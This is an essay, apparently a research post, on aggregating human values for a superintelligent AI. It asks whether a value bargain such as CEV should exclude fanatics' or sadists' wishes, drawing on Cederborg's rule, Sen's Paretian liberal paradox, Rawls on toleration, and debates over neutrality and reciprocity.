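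Another commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that such proposals deserve analysis but doubted that anyone would use them for the first very capable AI. He thinks developers will build AIs that follow instructions, because this is easier and because they would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that such an AI may only be the first step. The Arbital article on CEV assumes that a more limited AI comes first, and whoever controls it could later use it to build one that takes its goal from everybody. Cederborg also argued that they couldn't leave the choice of goal to the obedient AI, because it would need a way to settle disagreements between people before it could answer. His reply seems right as far as it goes, though Herd's point about where to spend scarce research time still stands.

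### Would it be enough to remove the cruelty?

The reader who worked through the cake example proposed something simpler in the same discussion. The AI could delete "utility-inverting" preferences, which are wishes for someone to fare badly for its own sake. It would delete a wish for Dave to suffer but keep a wish for him to stop cracking his knuckles. The reader anticipated an objection about another Gregg, not the one with the cells, who likes to watch heretics burn because he finds it beautiful. The reader's answer was that the AI could show him convincing images of burning heretics, which would satisfy him if his interest really were aesthetic.

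Cederborg replies with the example of George, who thinks it would be sort of nice, all else equal, if heretics underwent a certain treatment. George doesn't want them to suffer as such, and he can describe the treatment without mentioning their feelings, for example as whatever situation he himself would most regret being in. Showing him images of the treatment wouldn't satisfy him, because his wish is about what happens to the heretics, not what he believes or sees. His wish doesn't need to be strong either, because in the parliament a mild wish for something terrible is enough to frighten everyone else into concessions.

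Other people would want heretics punished because they can't accept an AI that neglects its duty. Cederborg thinks there are too many such motives to list, so a filter that works by listing them will always miss some. This is the best argument for his rule, which excludes George's wish, whatever his reasons, because the heretics don't approve of it.

### When is a wish about somebody?

The six test parties from the discussion of filters come out as follows, on an ordinary understanding of "about".

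| Party | Whom the wish is about | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadist | His victims | No, if they are parties to the bargain and unwilling |
| Believer | Heretics | No, unless it passes as concern for them |
| Parent | Her child's murderer | No, unless he approves |
| Egalitarian | People with more, and people with less | Only the wish that the poor have more |
| Activist | Animals, and perhaps farmers | Yes, if it isn't also about the farmers |
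| Status-seeker | Everyone he knows | Only if they agree to rank below him |

The rule handles the sadist and the believer well, and it handles the activist and the egalitarian better than Dworkin's distinction does. An egalitarian loses only the wish to make the rich poorer when nobody else would gain. But the result for the activist depends on how widely we read "about". Her plan would ruin the farmers, so if a wish is about everyone it would affect badly, the farmers can exclude hers. She might be able to exclude theirs too, if the loss of the animals would grieve her. Almost any use of land or energy deprives somebody of something, so this reading would bring back the universal veto.

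On a narrower reading, a preference is about a person only if it mentions or describes him. That reading would not cover the demand of a man who says he doesn't care about heretics and demands only that the AI be ethical, but who believes an ethical AI must punish them. Cederborg evidently means to cover this demand, because he proposes to protect the heretic by giving him a say over it.

A better test, like the one with Ann's lever, is whether someone ranks one of two futures above the other when they differ only in what happens to Steve. If he does, that preference is about Steve. By this test, George's preference is about Steve, and so is that of the man who talks only about the AI's ethics, since he would prefer the future in which Steve burns.

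The lever test fails when one change alters two people's lives. Suppose Ann wants to leave Ben, who would be miserable without her. Her wish concerns them both, so if everyone concerned has to approve, she needs Ben's permission, which he won't give. Most people would say the decision is hers, because nobody has a right to another person's company. But then the designer has to settle who gets to decide what, as Gauthier's designer had to settle who owned what before the bargaining began.

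### The inquisitor who means well

An inquisitor sincerely believes that pain will save Steve's soul. He wants Steve to burn for Steve's own good, so his wish may pass the concern clause. Idealisation would help if his belief were a mistake of fact, since he would learn that the pain saves nobody. It would help less if he thought that dying in the true faith was good for a person in itself.

The outcome then depends on who decides what counts as concern. If the inquisitor's sincerity is enough, he has the same leverage as a fanatic. If the designer decides, they need a theory of what is good for people, which is the sort of judgement the rule was supposed to avoid. If Steve decides, the concern clause adds nothing to the approval clause.

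The concern clause causes trouble even without an inquisitor. Suppose everyone wants Dave to stop cracking his knuckles because they think the habit is bad for him. Their wish is now a kind of concern, so the AI may count it, and billions of people outweigh him. The 2023 rule can therefore violate Cederborg's 2025 condition. The obvious fix is to drop the concern clause. Little would be lost, since most people would approve of others' kindness towards them. Those who lost help would mainly be people who don't want it but whom others think need it, and many of them would welcome the change.

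Requiring Steve's approval raises the question of whether the AI should consult him as he is now or as he would be after idealisation. The present Steve may refuse a preference out of ignorance. The idealised Steve would be better informed, but he might also have converted to the fanatics' religion and so approve of a punishment that the present Steve dreads.

### Should a murderer have a veto?

Most people have less sympathy for the approval clause when the person it protects has done something terrible. The parent of the murdered child wants the killer to suffer for 20 years, and he objects. Her wish for other children to be safe still counts as concern for those children, and the wishes of everyone who fears him count too, so the parliament can agree to restrain him if that is the only way to protect people. But a superintelligent AI could probably prevent a second murder without a prison,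 and then the parent's view of what he deserves would have no effect.

Someone who thinks punishment is justified only by its good effects will be content with this, but someone who believes in desert will find it perverse, especially because of how it treats remorse. A murderer who comes to feel remorse may think he deserves to be punished, and would then approve of the parent's wish. One who feels none would refuse. The rule therefore allows punishment only for offenders who have repented, and spares those who would offend again.

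A designer could make an exception for people who have seriously wronged others. But the believer thinks heresy is a serious wrong, so to keep the exception from covering heretics, somebody would have to rule that he is mistaken.

### Stones, sunlight and other shared things

Some conflicts involve no preferences about any person. In Cederborg's temple example, two believers want the AI to use the same stones for different buildings. He then supposes that the AI ignores every preference that refers to a human or to the AI itself, along with any that is hateful, dangerous or hard to satisfy. If this AI does nothing, someone else's misaligned AI will later destroy the stones and kill everyone. Each believer regards that as an accident, like an earthquake, and prefers it to having the wrong temple built deliberately. The AI therefore can't take any action that both would accept.

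This is a serious problem for a rule that gives everyone a veto, but not for the parliament. Cederborg notes that neither believer would have a special advantage there, since hardly anyone else minds which temple the AI builds. They can take turns, accept copies or lose the vote. Giving people a say over preferences about themselves doesn't settle such disputes, but it doesn't need to if the bargaining can settle them without giving extra influence to people who wish others harm.

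But people can do great damage without wishing anybody harm. A man might find the night sky so beautiful that he wants the Sun put out, though he would be delighted if everyone else could survive in the dark. His wish still counts under Cederborg's rule because it is about the Sun, so under the random draw others have as much to fear from his ballot as from a fanatic's. They might offer him a dark planet of his own, but if he insists on putting out our Sun, he has as much bargaining power as a fanatic. People can therefore still gain bargaining power by not caring whether others get hurt, even though Cederborg's rule stops them from gaining it by wanting to hurt others.

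### The Prude and the Lewd

Economists studied a limited say of this kind long before anyone proposed it for an AI. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. He wrote that whether you sleep on your back or your belly is your own business, even if most of the community is "nosey" enough to have a view. He formalized this idea in what he called an extremely weak form, giving each of at least two people the final say over a single pair of outcomes. Even this conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which society should not choose one outcome if everybody prefers another.

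In Amartya Sen's example, as retold by the economics website Econlib, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Mr Prude reads it, Mr Lewd reads it or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Mr Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three comparisons.

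1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake. He would rather not, so "nobody" beats "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's. He would like to, so "Lewd" beats "nobody".
3. Both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd".

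Every outcome loses to another, so society has no acceptable choice. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) summarises the theorem roughly as follows: any method of social choice that meets two standard requirements will, in some possible situations, either leave at least one person without any rights or accept an option when everybody prefers another.

Under Cederborg's rule, the two men get the outcome their rights produce. Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book is about Lewd, who objects. Lewd's wish that Prude read it is about Prude, who also objects. The AI ignores both wishes, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. If each man scores his best outcome at 2, his middle one at 1 and his worst at 0, Prude gets 0 and Lewd gets 1. If Prude had read the book instead, he would have got 1 and Lewd 2.

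If each person is given a say over preferences about them, a bargain can end in an outcome that every party would exchange for the same alternative. That is a problem for a procedure whose attraction is that people would agree to it. It happens only when people care more about each other's private lives than about their own, but a population of billions will include many such pairs.

Later writers have not found an easy solution. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition, and concluded that it runs into a version of the same paradox. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung recently proved that the conflict can still arise when rights take account of the fact that people understand the same events differently, which some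 had hoped would soften it. This matters for the lever test because the believer may insist that burning a heretic concerns the cosmic order and not the heretic.

Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, get a positive result by letting a person decide only when his choice imposes no "strong negative externalities" on others. If Lewd's reading would distress Prude badly enough, Lewd loses the right to decide. For a value bargain, this repair is worse than the paradox, because the more a person minds what others do in private, the less freedom those others have, so fanatics would benefit most.

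### Can people sell their protections?

Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. The approval clause already allows this, since each man can approve of the other's wish in return for the same favour. Once both wishes count, both men get the outcome they prefer. Each would then be tempted to cheat, Prude by putting the book down and Lewd by picking it up. In ordinary life somebody would have to watch them, but a powerful AI could hold them to the bargain.

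If people can sell their protections, the fanatics could offer a heretic resources in exchange for her approval of her punishment. They would have to compensate her for accepting it, whereas before she made concessions to avoid it. In the example, even the whole future would not be enough to compensate her for the lesser punishment. The fanatics might still be able to pay a few people to kneel once a year.

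The order of the negotiations matters. A designer could first settle the whole bargain without the ignored preferences, and only then let people waive their protections in exchange for something they want. In the case where Ann and Ben each care about one dimension of the unit, Ben held back a quarter of the dimension that only Ann wanted when his spite counted from the beginning. If the bargain is settled first, each gets everything they care about. Ben then has nothing left that Ann wants, so he gains nothing from his spite.

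Some people would still forbid the sale of certain protections. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) examines the principle that adults should be free to make voluntary agreements with one another. It points out that the principle depends on what counts as voluntary and what counts as coercive, a question economists have discussed very little. It then looks for general rules about when to override free contract, without appealing to rights or duties. A designer who wanted to stop people from selling their approval would need either such rules or a moral argument. Most of the worry disappears if a heretic who says no keeps a good life, but it returns if she would lose something else she loves by saying no.

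### Victims with no delegate

A person can be badly hurt through harm to others. Cederborg (2024), in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, considers a proposal to draw a boundary around a person, Steve, that an AI must not cross. Even if the AI affects nothing inside the boundary and learns nothing about what happens there, it can still hurt Steve by creating minds he cares about and hurting them without telling him.

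Under Cederborg's modified parliament, if a fanatic wants the AI to create and torture new minds because Steve would hate it, the AI ignores the wish because it is about Steve. But a sadist who has never heard of Steve may want to torture new minds simply because he enjoys it, and that wish is about the new minds. As Cederborg states the rule, it protects the individuals whose wishes the AI consults. The new minds are not among them, so the sadist's wish counts. Steve's delegate, who cares about the new minds, then has to offer the sadist something to drop it. This gives the sadist the kind of bargaining power that the rule took from the fanatic, and he could demand Steve's approval for other things in return. The rule therefore cannot fully protect the people in the bargain unless it also protects those outside it.

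Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that CEV should include all sentient beings, whereas the standard proposal counts only humans alive at the time. He compares the standard proposal with two imaginary ones, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI and one that extrapolates only men. Both might turn out well, since a chief executive who reflected for long enough might care equally about everyone. We would still reject them, because everyone left out would depend on the goodwill of those included.

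Animals and digital minds are in that position now, and Moret thinks their prospects are worse. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already inflict immense suffering on farm animals for the sake of taste. He lists possible results including the spread of wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets, programs inside the AI that can suffer, and simulations that people run for entertainment or to satisfy sadistic wishes. Defenders of the standard version reply that if animals and digital minds ought to count, idealised humans will see this and look after them. That may be true, but we would not accept the same assurance from the chief executive.

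Giving delegates to beings who don't exist yet is difficult, since which of them will exist depends on the outcome of the bargain. If possible minds had votes, a party could multiply its influence by proposing to create billions of minds who agreed with it. Cederborg's rule suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the AI ignores any preference about such minds that they would not approve of, such as a sadist's wish for an unwilling victim, but they have no vote on anything else.

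A man who wants servants might still get them by asking for minds designed to approve of serving him. Approval protects Steve because nobody designed him to give it, and it is worth much less from a mind built to give it. To exclude such minds, a designer would have to decide which ways of making a mind are acceptable, much as Morris's approach required someone to decide which kinds of upbringing are.

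Existing animals raise the opposite problem. Nobody designed them to please us, so the protection might be too strong for most people to accept. A hen can't consider a proposal, but it is hard to imagine an idealised hen approving of the farmer's plans for her. If she had the same say as Steve, the AI would ignore the farmer's wish to slaughter her, and the animal-rights activist would win most of her case before the bargaining began. Most people today eat meat, and the rule would exclude one of their ordinary wishes along with the fanatics' wish for a hell.

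## Does leaving preferences out destroy the neutrality that justified bargaining?

Advocates of bargaining told people that nobody would have to judge whose values were good. A farmer who learns that the AI will ignore his plans for his hens therefore has grounds for complaint, because somebody has judged his values. A woman who openly hates her neighbour and bargains for his ruin without threatening anyone has the same complaint if her preferences are left out.

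### What the excluded party can say

Bargaining was meant to spare the builder from choosing one list of values for everybody. The woman complains that leaving out some wishes brings that choice back, because somebody has to decide which wishes are bad enough to exclude. Arbital describes an imaginary sceptic with a similar suspicion, who thinks that whoever picks the way of combining people's wishes decides what the AI will do, and that any claim to a higher justice is "nothing but sophistry".

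The physicists Millikan and Nannikan disagree about the electron, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence because each expected the evidence to favour him. If Millikan may first exclude any evidence he finds absurd, Nannikan has no reason to accept the arrangement.

Arbital's discussion of the ancient Greeks also supports her. Greek builders would have told an AI to bring about glorious deaths in battle, so CEV is meant to work out what they would want if they knew more. If they checked the result before acting on it, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths and stop the machine. The article calls the temptation to do this a moral hazard, since overriding the output defeats the purpose of computing it. A designer who excludes certain wishes beforehand because he is horrified by what they might lead to makes the same mistake at an earlier stage, unless he has a better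 reason.

She can also ask why the designer doesn't build an AI that simply does what is objectively good, if he may leave out the fanatics' wishes because they are objectively bad. The commenter on Cederborg's post who thought fanatics were rare raised this question. Finally, she supported the project because it would count her wishes along with everybody else's, and now that it won't, she may as well fight it.

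The weakest part of this argument is the demand to aim at the good directly. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each had an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right would be under 3%. A designer who needs only one would have a 70% chance of getting it right, and "don't torture people who object" is surely a safer bet than the average entry. The designer can therefore consistently rule out a hellish future without claiming to know what an ideal one should contain.

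But this only shows that he needs to make fewer judgements than someone who writes a full list. He still makes one, and the woman wants to know what entitles him to make it.

### Three things neutrality could mean

Liberal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's later book of that name, describes a view shared by libertarian and egalitarian liberals that the principles behind people's rights should be justified without relying on any particular conception of the good life. This is neutrality of justification, and a designer violates it if he leaves out a preference because he thinks it is bad.

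Neutrality of procedure means treating every wish the same way, whatever its object. Nash's rule is neutral in this sense because it treats Ann's utility the same whether it comes from land, prayer or solitude. Neutrality of effect means that the procedure benefits no way of life more than another, compared with some baseline.

People can take a side without judging its value. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, gives the example of legislators who don't know whether a religion is true but make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen people's respect for the state. They have not judged the religion's value, but most people would say that they have taken its side.

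No bargain is neutral in its effects, with or without exclusions. Under the plain Nash rule, Ben got more when he was spiteful and less when he was kind. Any procedure that includes a second person will disappoint Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. The woman therefore can't object that exclusion has unequal effects, because the bargain she prefers also has unequal effects. Her complaint has to be about the designer's reasons or procedure, and the proposed rules differ on both.

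| Rule | Can its defender avoid judging values? | Does it handle every wish alike? | Who does worse under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on threats | Yes | Yes, because it limits what people do, whatever they want | People whose main asset is the power to harm |
| Gauthier's proviso | Only if the parties already accept who owns what | Yes, because it changes only the starting point | People who now gain by force |
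| Goodin's test of what a person would disown | Mostly | Yes, by each person's own standards | People with strong urges that they regret |
| Harsanyi's list of bad motives | No | No | The malicious, and perhaps the justly angry |
| Dworkin's distinction | Yes, if the reason is double counting | No | Anyone whose main cause is other people |
| Ng's welfare rule | No, because it assumes that only happiness counts | Yes, because it counts feelings whatever they are about | People who care about more than how they feel |
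| Yudkowsky's fallback | Yes, if the reason is reciprocity | No | People who would use power selfishly |
| Cederborg's say for each person | Doubtful, because it assumes that a person's life is her own business | No | People with plans for others |

The ban on threats keeps both kinds of neutrality, Harsanyi's list keeps neither, and most of the other proposals keep only one. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* claims that its rule protects each person without giving anyone special treatment. That is true, because the fanatic has the same say over the heretics' wishes about him as they have over his wishes about them. But a rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden some people more than others, as a ban on beef would burden butchers more than vegetarians.

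### Neutral for a reason

Whether losing neutrality matters depends on why people wanted it. Patten distinguishes between neutrality as a master principle that constrains every other justification and neutrality as a consequence of something else. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway for a non-neutral reason: it wants to stay friends with Sweden, which is neutral for reasons of its own. Patten likewise derives the state's neutrality from the non-neutral value of giving people a fair opportunity to run their own lives.

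On this account the exclusions aren't ad hoc. Neutrality is meant to give people a fair opportunity for self-determination, and a state that extended neutral treatment to people hostile to others' self-determination would deny those others that opportunity. Patten adds that someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a view would contradict himself, because he would be complaining that the state fails to respect his opportunity to run his own life while asking it to remedy this by taking the same opportunity away from other people.

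The woman who hates her neighbour does not contradict herself if she cares nothing for self-determination. She can then appeal only to what the advocates of bargaining promised. Levine and colleagues (2025) gave avoiding domination as a reason to base an AI's decisions on contracts, and helping her ruin her neighbour against his will would not avoid domination.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to making neutrality the overriding principle. They write that agreement appeals precisely because it avoids a universal account of which consequences are better or worse. But they also ask what makes an agreement fair. It may be enough that everyone gains relative to a fair initial bargaining position. Or, as they read Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people may have to recognise one another as reasonable, and an AI's goals may need a justification that nobody can reasonably reject.

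The word "reasonable" excludes a good deal here. In Rawls's later work, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. A doctrine whose followers would force it on everyone else is unreasonable. Its followers keep their rights as citizens, but nobody has to shape the basic principles to suit them. The fanatics who want heretics burned clearly hold such a doctrine. The woman is a harder case, since she offers terms and would keep to them. Excluding her requires judging that her terms are unfair, which is no longer a judgement about how she bargains.

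Arbital gives several motives for CEV, and they have different implications for exclusion. Common decency, which the article calls not being a jerk, supports leaving out a wish to burn heretics at least as much as including it, because one could be a jerk to the heretics too. Humility, which the example of the Greeks illustrates, does count against exclusion, because the builders could be wrong about what people deserve and a filter might make their mistake permanent. Yudkowsky wanted people's idealised selves to be able to rewrite the outcome, which would reduce this danger, although they couldn't undo torture that had already happened. The remaining motive is to prevent a fight over who rules the world. Whether exclusion makes a fight more likely depends on how many people would resist it and how powerful they are.

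### Including everything was never neutral either

A defender of exclusion can reply that the woman is comparing it with a neutral procedure that never existed, because somebody had already decided who would count, how to idealise them and what would happen if they disagreed.

A reader of the Arbital article pointed out that there are many ways to decide who counts. One could give equal weight to every living person, to every creature that has wishes to extrapolate, or to every human who has ever lived. One could also weight people by their present influence, or include future generations. The reader thought that someone could argue for any of these, and that none was the obvious choice for everyone to agree on.

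Idealising preferences requires a further judgement. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to Harsanyi's step from what people want to what they would "truly" want, which resembles the step in CEV. Peter may be able to imagine being Paul, but if some versions of Paul are reasonable and others are not, Peter has to choose which Paul to be, and he has only his own standards to choose by. Heath repeats a critic's example from the Bible, in which Naboth refuses King Ahab's offer of cash or better land for his vineyard. The critic says that accepting would have been rational, but that Naboth had a right to be irrational. Idealisation might have replaced his wish to keep the vineyard with a willingness to sell it, even though he wished nobody any harm.

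The designer's choice of disagreement point is not neutral either, since keeping the parliament's random draw helps the fanatics and dropping it hurts them.

This reply refutes the idea that counting every wish is the natural default and that only exclusion needs a defence, but it doesn't support any particular exclusion. A designer who wanted to leave out atheists could also truthfully say that the procedure was never neutral. A designer needs a further reason to exclude particular wishes, and if that reason is that he dislikes what the fanatics get, he has judged their values after all. He could instead choose a disagreement point on general grounds and accept whatever it gave the fanatics, but no candidate proposed so far removes the advantage of a man who would rather see the unit wasted than see Ann do well.

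### People who would not listen to others

Reciprocity looks more promising because it appeals to the excluded person's own principles. Arbital uses it to defend Yudkowsky's fallback, which filters out people who would misuse unchecked power. Suppose Alice, who has contributed nothing to the project, demands that the builders generously include the version of her that would turn on them if it had the power. They can answer that they will try including it first. If the result is bad enough and they leave that version out, she has no grounds to rebuke them, since by her own standards acting unilaterally is fine.

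Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, makes the same argument about religious sects that would suppress others. He says that to complain is to claim that somebody has violated a principle both sides accept. So a sect that denies others liberty when it can has no right to complain when they deny it the same liberty.

Contract theorists can go further than leaving preferences out. Morris expects that Gauthier's theory would give no moral standing to rational people who throw bombs into crowded restaurants.

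The argument works against anyone whose principle is that the strong may do as they like. Rawls saw that it does not work against the sincere zealot, whose principle is that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. That principle is general and makes no exception for him. If he became a heretic, he would want others to stop him too. He may think the builders have no right to act unilaterally, because they are acting on a falsehood.

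So the question to ask each hostile party is what he would have to accept from other people if everyone lived by his principle.

| Party | What others could do to him in return | Could he accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener | Commit themselves never to pay | Not without losing everything the threat was for |
| Dennis | Own the world themselves | No |
| Man who refuses any AI that spares heretics | Refuse every compromise with him | Yes, but he then has no agreement to appeal to |
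| Sadist who wants to hurt other parties | Let other sadists choose him | Almost never |
| Sadist who wants to create his own victims | Create and torture minds of their own | Yes, gladly |
| Spiteful Ben | Count Ann's spite against him | Yes |
| Believer who wants heretics punished | Burn him if he were the heretic | Yes, if he is sincere |

Reciprocity alone therefore justifies ignoring threats and demands to rule, and going ahead without somebody who won't bargain. It doesn't justify excluding the wish of the sadist who creates his own victims, because the rule he proposes treats every party equally and the only people it hurts have no vote. To exclude that wish, the designer has to hold that the victims matter, and to exclude the believer's, he has to hold that a person's religious errors don't entitle anyone to hurt her. Both are moral premises, though most readers will readily accept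 them.

Rawls's answer to the zealot relies on his original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. He argues that nobody there could agree to let one interpretation of religious truth bind all citizens. He also makes a point that depends less on this setup. Even if everyone ought to obey God, it doesn't follow that any person or institution has the authority to interfere with someone else's understanding of what God requires. The believer needs a further premise to establish that authority, and God's existence alone doesn't supply it.

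### No complaint, but still a wrong

Reciprocity has another limit, which Arbital's defence of the fallback doesn't address. Even if Alice cannot complain, it doesn't follow that the builders may leave her out. Rawls argues that other people may object on principle when somebody denies a sect its liberty without sufficient reason, and that just people should be guided by justice and "not by the fact that the unjust cannot complain". He allows tolerant citizens to restrict an intolerant sect only when they sincerely and with reason believe that their own security and free institutions are in danger.

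This standard supports only some exclusions from the bargain. The heretics in the parliament end up tortured, so their security is at stake and they may refuse to count the wish for a hell. Ben's dislike of Ann's quarter of the unit endangers nobody, so Rawls's standard gives no reason to ignore it. It also doesn't justify dropping a selfish person's harmless wishes, which the fallback may do.

Rawls also requires the case for a restriction to rest on observation and reasoning that everybody recognises. Thomas Aquinas thought that heretics deserved death because corrupting the faith, which is the life of the soul, is far graver than counterfeiting money, and counterfeiters were already liable to execution. Nobody outside his faith can check that premise. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau also refused to tolerate certain believers, but because they expected those believers to disturb the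 peace, a prediction that experience could disprove. A designer who ignores the wish to burn heretics can cite a fact that anyone can check, that the heretics don't want to burn, without saying whether heresy is a sin.

The comparison with religious toleration has limits, however. According to Medina's *Militant Intolerant People*, Rawls's later theory protects even the advocacy of subversion, accepts restrictions on speech that is intended to incite imminent violence and likely to cause it, and would curb the broad freedom of speech only in a constitutional crisis. Medina finds these commitments hard to reconcile, but they all assume a gap between saying that heretics should burn and burning them. A value bargain has no such gap, because any wish that counts changes what the AI does. Rawls also hoped that intolerant people would come to value liberty after living under it, and a bargain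 that fixes an AI's goal once leaves no time for that.

Arbital has a separate argument for shutting the AI down if the contributors reject the second result as well. If someone says that fairness requires running it, the contributors can reply that their own power may not be used against them, and that they have no duty to run something they would regret having built. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on what the excluded person would have done. But it only supports shutting the AI down, not running a version that leaves out Alice's wishes, because she will have to live in the world that version makes.

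### Would the parties adopt the rule themselves?

The neatest defence would be that the parties themselves would agree to exclude hostile wishes, so nobody would have imposed the exclusion, but this is hard to show because the hostile parties also take part in the agreement.

If hell is 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, then under Nash's rule the one man among the hundred parties who sincerely values running a hell gets 11% of the future when his wish counts and 1% when it doesn't. Suppose the hundred first bargain over whether to ignore such wishes, and every wish counts in the main bargain if they can't agree. The man won't give up ten percentage points for nothing. The others can get his consent by giving him those ten points from their own shares, but then everybody has what they would have had if his wish had counted.

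Suppose the rule applies unless the parties agree to drop it. Then it is the man who has to make an offer, and he has only his 1% to give. The first bargain depends entirely on its default. If the parties bargain over the default, they need another default for that negotiation, and so on. The regress ends only if somebody sets a default without bargaining.

Rawls's original position prevents this by hiding from the parties who they are. If each of the hundred might turn out to be anyone, each has a 99% chance of being a heretic. In the invented example where the lesser punishment was worth −1,000 to a heretic, a world that inflicts it is worth about −990 to someone who doesn't know which side she will be on, so she would vote to exclude hell from the options.

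That is a good argument for anyone willing to reason this way. Patten quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that the original position presupposes a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best one can wish for someone is that he pursue his own path unimpeded. Rawls lets his parties know that they have moral convictions, though not which ones, and requires them to accept that the agreed principles override those convictions. The believer holds that nothing overrides God's command, so he can enter the original position only by setting aside the belief that made him want to punish heretics.

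People may also be ignorant of the outcome without any thought experiment. Arbital recommends agreeing on a procedure early, before anybody has computed the answer. At that stage Alice can offer Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason to extrapolate her values rather than Bob's, but they could all settle on the obvious middle ground of extrapolating everyone. The same uncertainty could persuade people to accept protections. Suppose there are two sects of equal size, each of which values burning the other at 1 and its own burning at −100. If a random draw decides which sect gets its way, each expects 0.5 − 50 = −49.5, so both would agree that the AI must ignore wishes to burn anybody, even if neither became more tolerant. Rawls remarks that the principle of equal liberty arose historically with religious toleration.

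A truce of this kind works only if both sides are afraid. Nobody wants to hurt Cederborg's fanatics, so by signing they would give up a great deal for protection they don't need. In a real population, many people who approve of hell for others may have enemies who would like to send them there, and they would have reason to sign. But the draw frightens people only while they don't know that they are safe, and after idealisation their delegates will know exactly who wants what. So if a truce is possible, actual people would have to make it before idealisation.

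### Reasons for people of goodwill

Harsanyi instead appealed to goodwill, which gives a clear reason to exclude the sadist, including one who creates his own victims. But a party who entered the bargain only to get as much as he could need not accept that reason.

Harsanyi knew that he could not persuade such a person by argument. In the essay reprinted by Sen and Williams, he concludes that even the most careful analysis of rationality cannot show that being rational commits anyone to a humanitarian morality. In his view, reasoning can only show people who want to serve common human interests how to do so. This didn't trouble him, because he thought people can discuss moral questions rationally only if they already share some basic moral commitments.

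That undercuts the hope of justifying the AI's goal to everyone. Heath objects to a similar concession elsewhere in Harsanyi's theory, saying that Harsanyi should either accept the consequences of his principles or give them up. Defenders of bargaining face the same choice if their principle is that no value may ever count against another. But few people need a principle that strong. Someone can want a bargain because it prevents domination, exclude the wishes that amount to domination, and remain neutral between opera and football, or between Christianity and atheism. They can't, however, claim to be neutral towards the woman who hates her neighbour.

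A designer who openly relies on a narrow moral premise about cruelty can exclude cruel preferences and still count people's concern for others. Dworkin's and Ng's rules avoid condemning anyone's wishes as cruel, but as a result they also ignore an activist's wish to help animals and a mother's wish for her child to be real.

### Who would fight over the AI's goal?

The woman's last point was that she now has a reason to oppose the project. The commenter who thought fanatics were rare takes this seriously, because excluding people from the bargain makes agreement harder and might lead to a war over the AI's goal, which could be catastrophic. But the commenter thinks fanatics are so unpopular that excluding them would probably be safe.

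Anyone who argues for including every preference to keep the peace must also consider the people this would provoke. If one fanatic in a hundred can get the other ninety-nine tortured, those ninety-nine have a far stronger reason to sabotage the project than the fanatic would have if his wish to torture them were left out. A builder who wants as few enemies as possible should therefore leave it out.

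Broader exclusions do worse in this respect. If the designer refused to count the parent's wish to see her child's murderer punished, or the farmer's wish to slaughter his hens, he would offend a large part of humanity. The hell survey's 11% would be nearly 900 million people if it held worldwide. Most of them would lose one wish and keep their say over everything else, which is a weaker reason to fight than losing their vote. Rousseau thought that people could not live in peace with neighbours they regarded as damned, and would have to torment or convert them. Rawls answers that experience has not borne this out. Plenty of people have put up with governments that refused to persecute on their behalf.

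If the purpose is to prevent a fight, though, it isn't clear why everybody should have an equal vote. The reader who listed the ways of deciding who counts also made this objection. The natural way to avoid conflict would be to give each person enough influence that he has no incentive to defect, but equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The reader doubted that growing wealth would remove the problem. Most people may just want a happy, normal life, but many also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and these wishes compete for the same resources.

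Arbital's choice of whom to include depends partly on who can cause trouble. It leaves out mammals and the dead partly because they will not protest or withdraw political support. But it includes young children and uncontacted tribes, mainly because ignoring powerless people who are alive would be a rotten thing to do. Morris quotes a passage in which David Hume argues that if rational creatures lived among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would strictly speaking owe them no justice. Artificial minds that a sadist creates for himself would be in that position.

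Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anybody will build an impartial AI for all humanity. They argue that building one would go against the incentives of every developer who could realistically do it, and that an attempt would more likely produce a tyranny of the creators' values. They prefer many AI systems governed by negotiated norms. Where an AI hardly affects outsiders, people who can't agree lose only the gains from cooperation, and each can run their own system. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one party's AI seriously harms others. That arrangement would settle many disputes without requiring anyone to be neutral, but not disputes in which one party wants to hurt another.

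Companies already decide which preferences their own products won't serve. The commenter describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as a giant list of special cases that often contradict one another, and doesn't expect that approach to work for a superintelligence. Seth Herd predicted in 2025 that developers will build AIs that follow instructions. If he is right, nobody will bargain over what to exclude. A company will decide what its AI refuses to do, and the AI will turn away a user who wants to hurt someone without any argument about neutrality. But if the same company built an AI that shaped everyone's future, it would be imposing its own list of values, which *Against Coercion* (2026) objects to.

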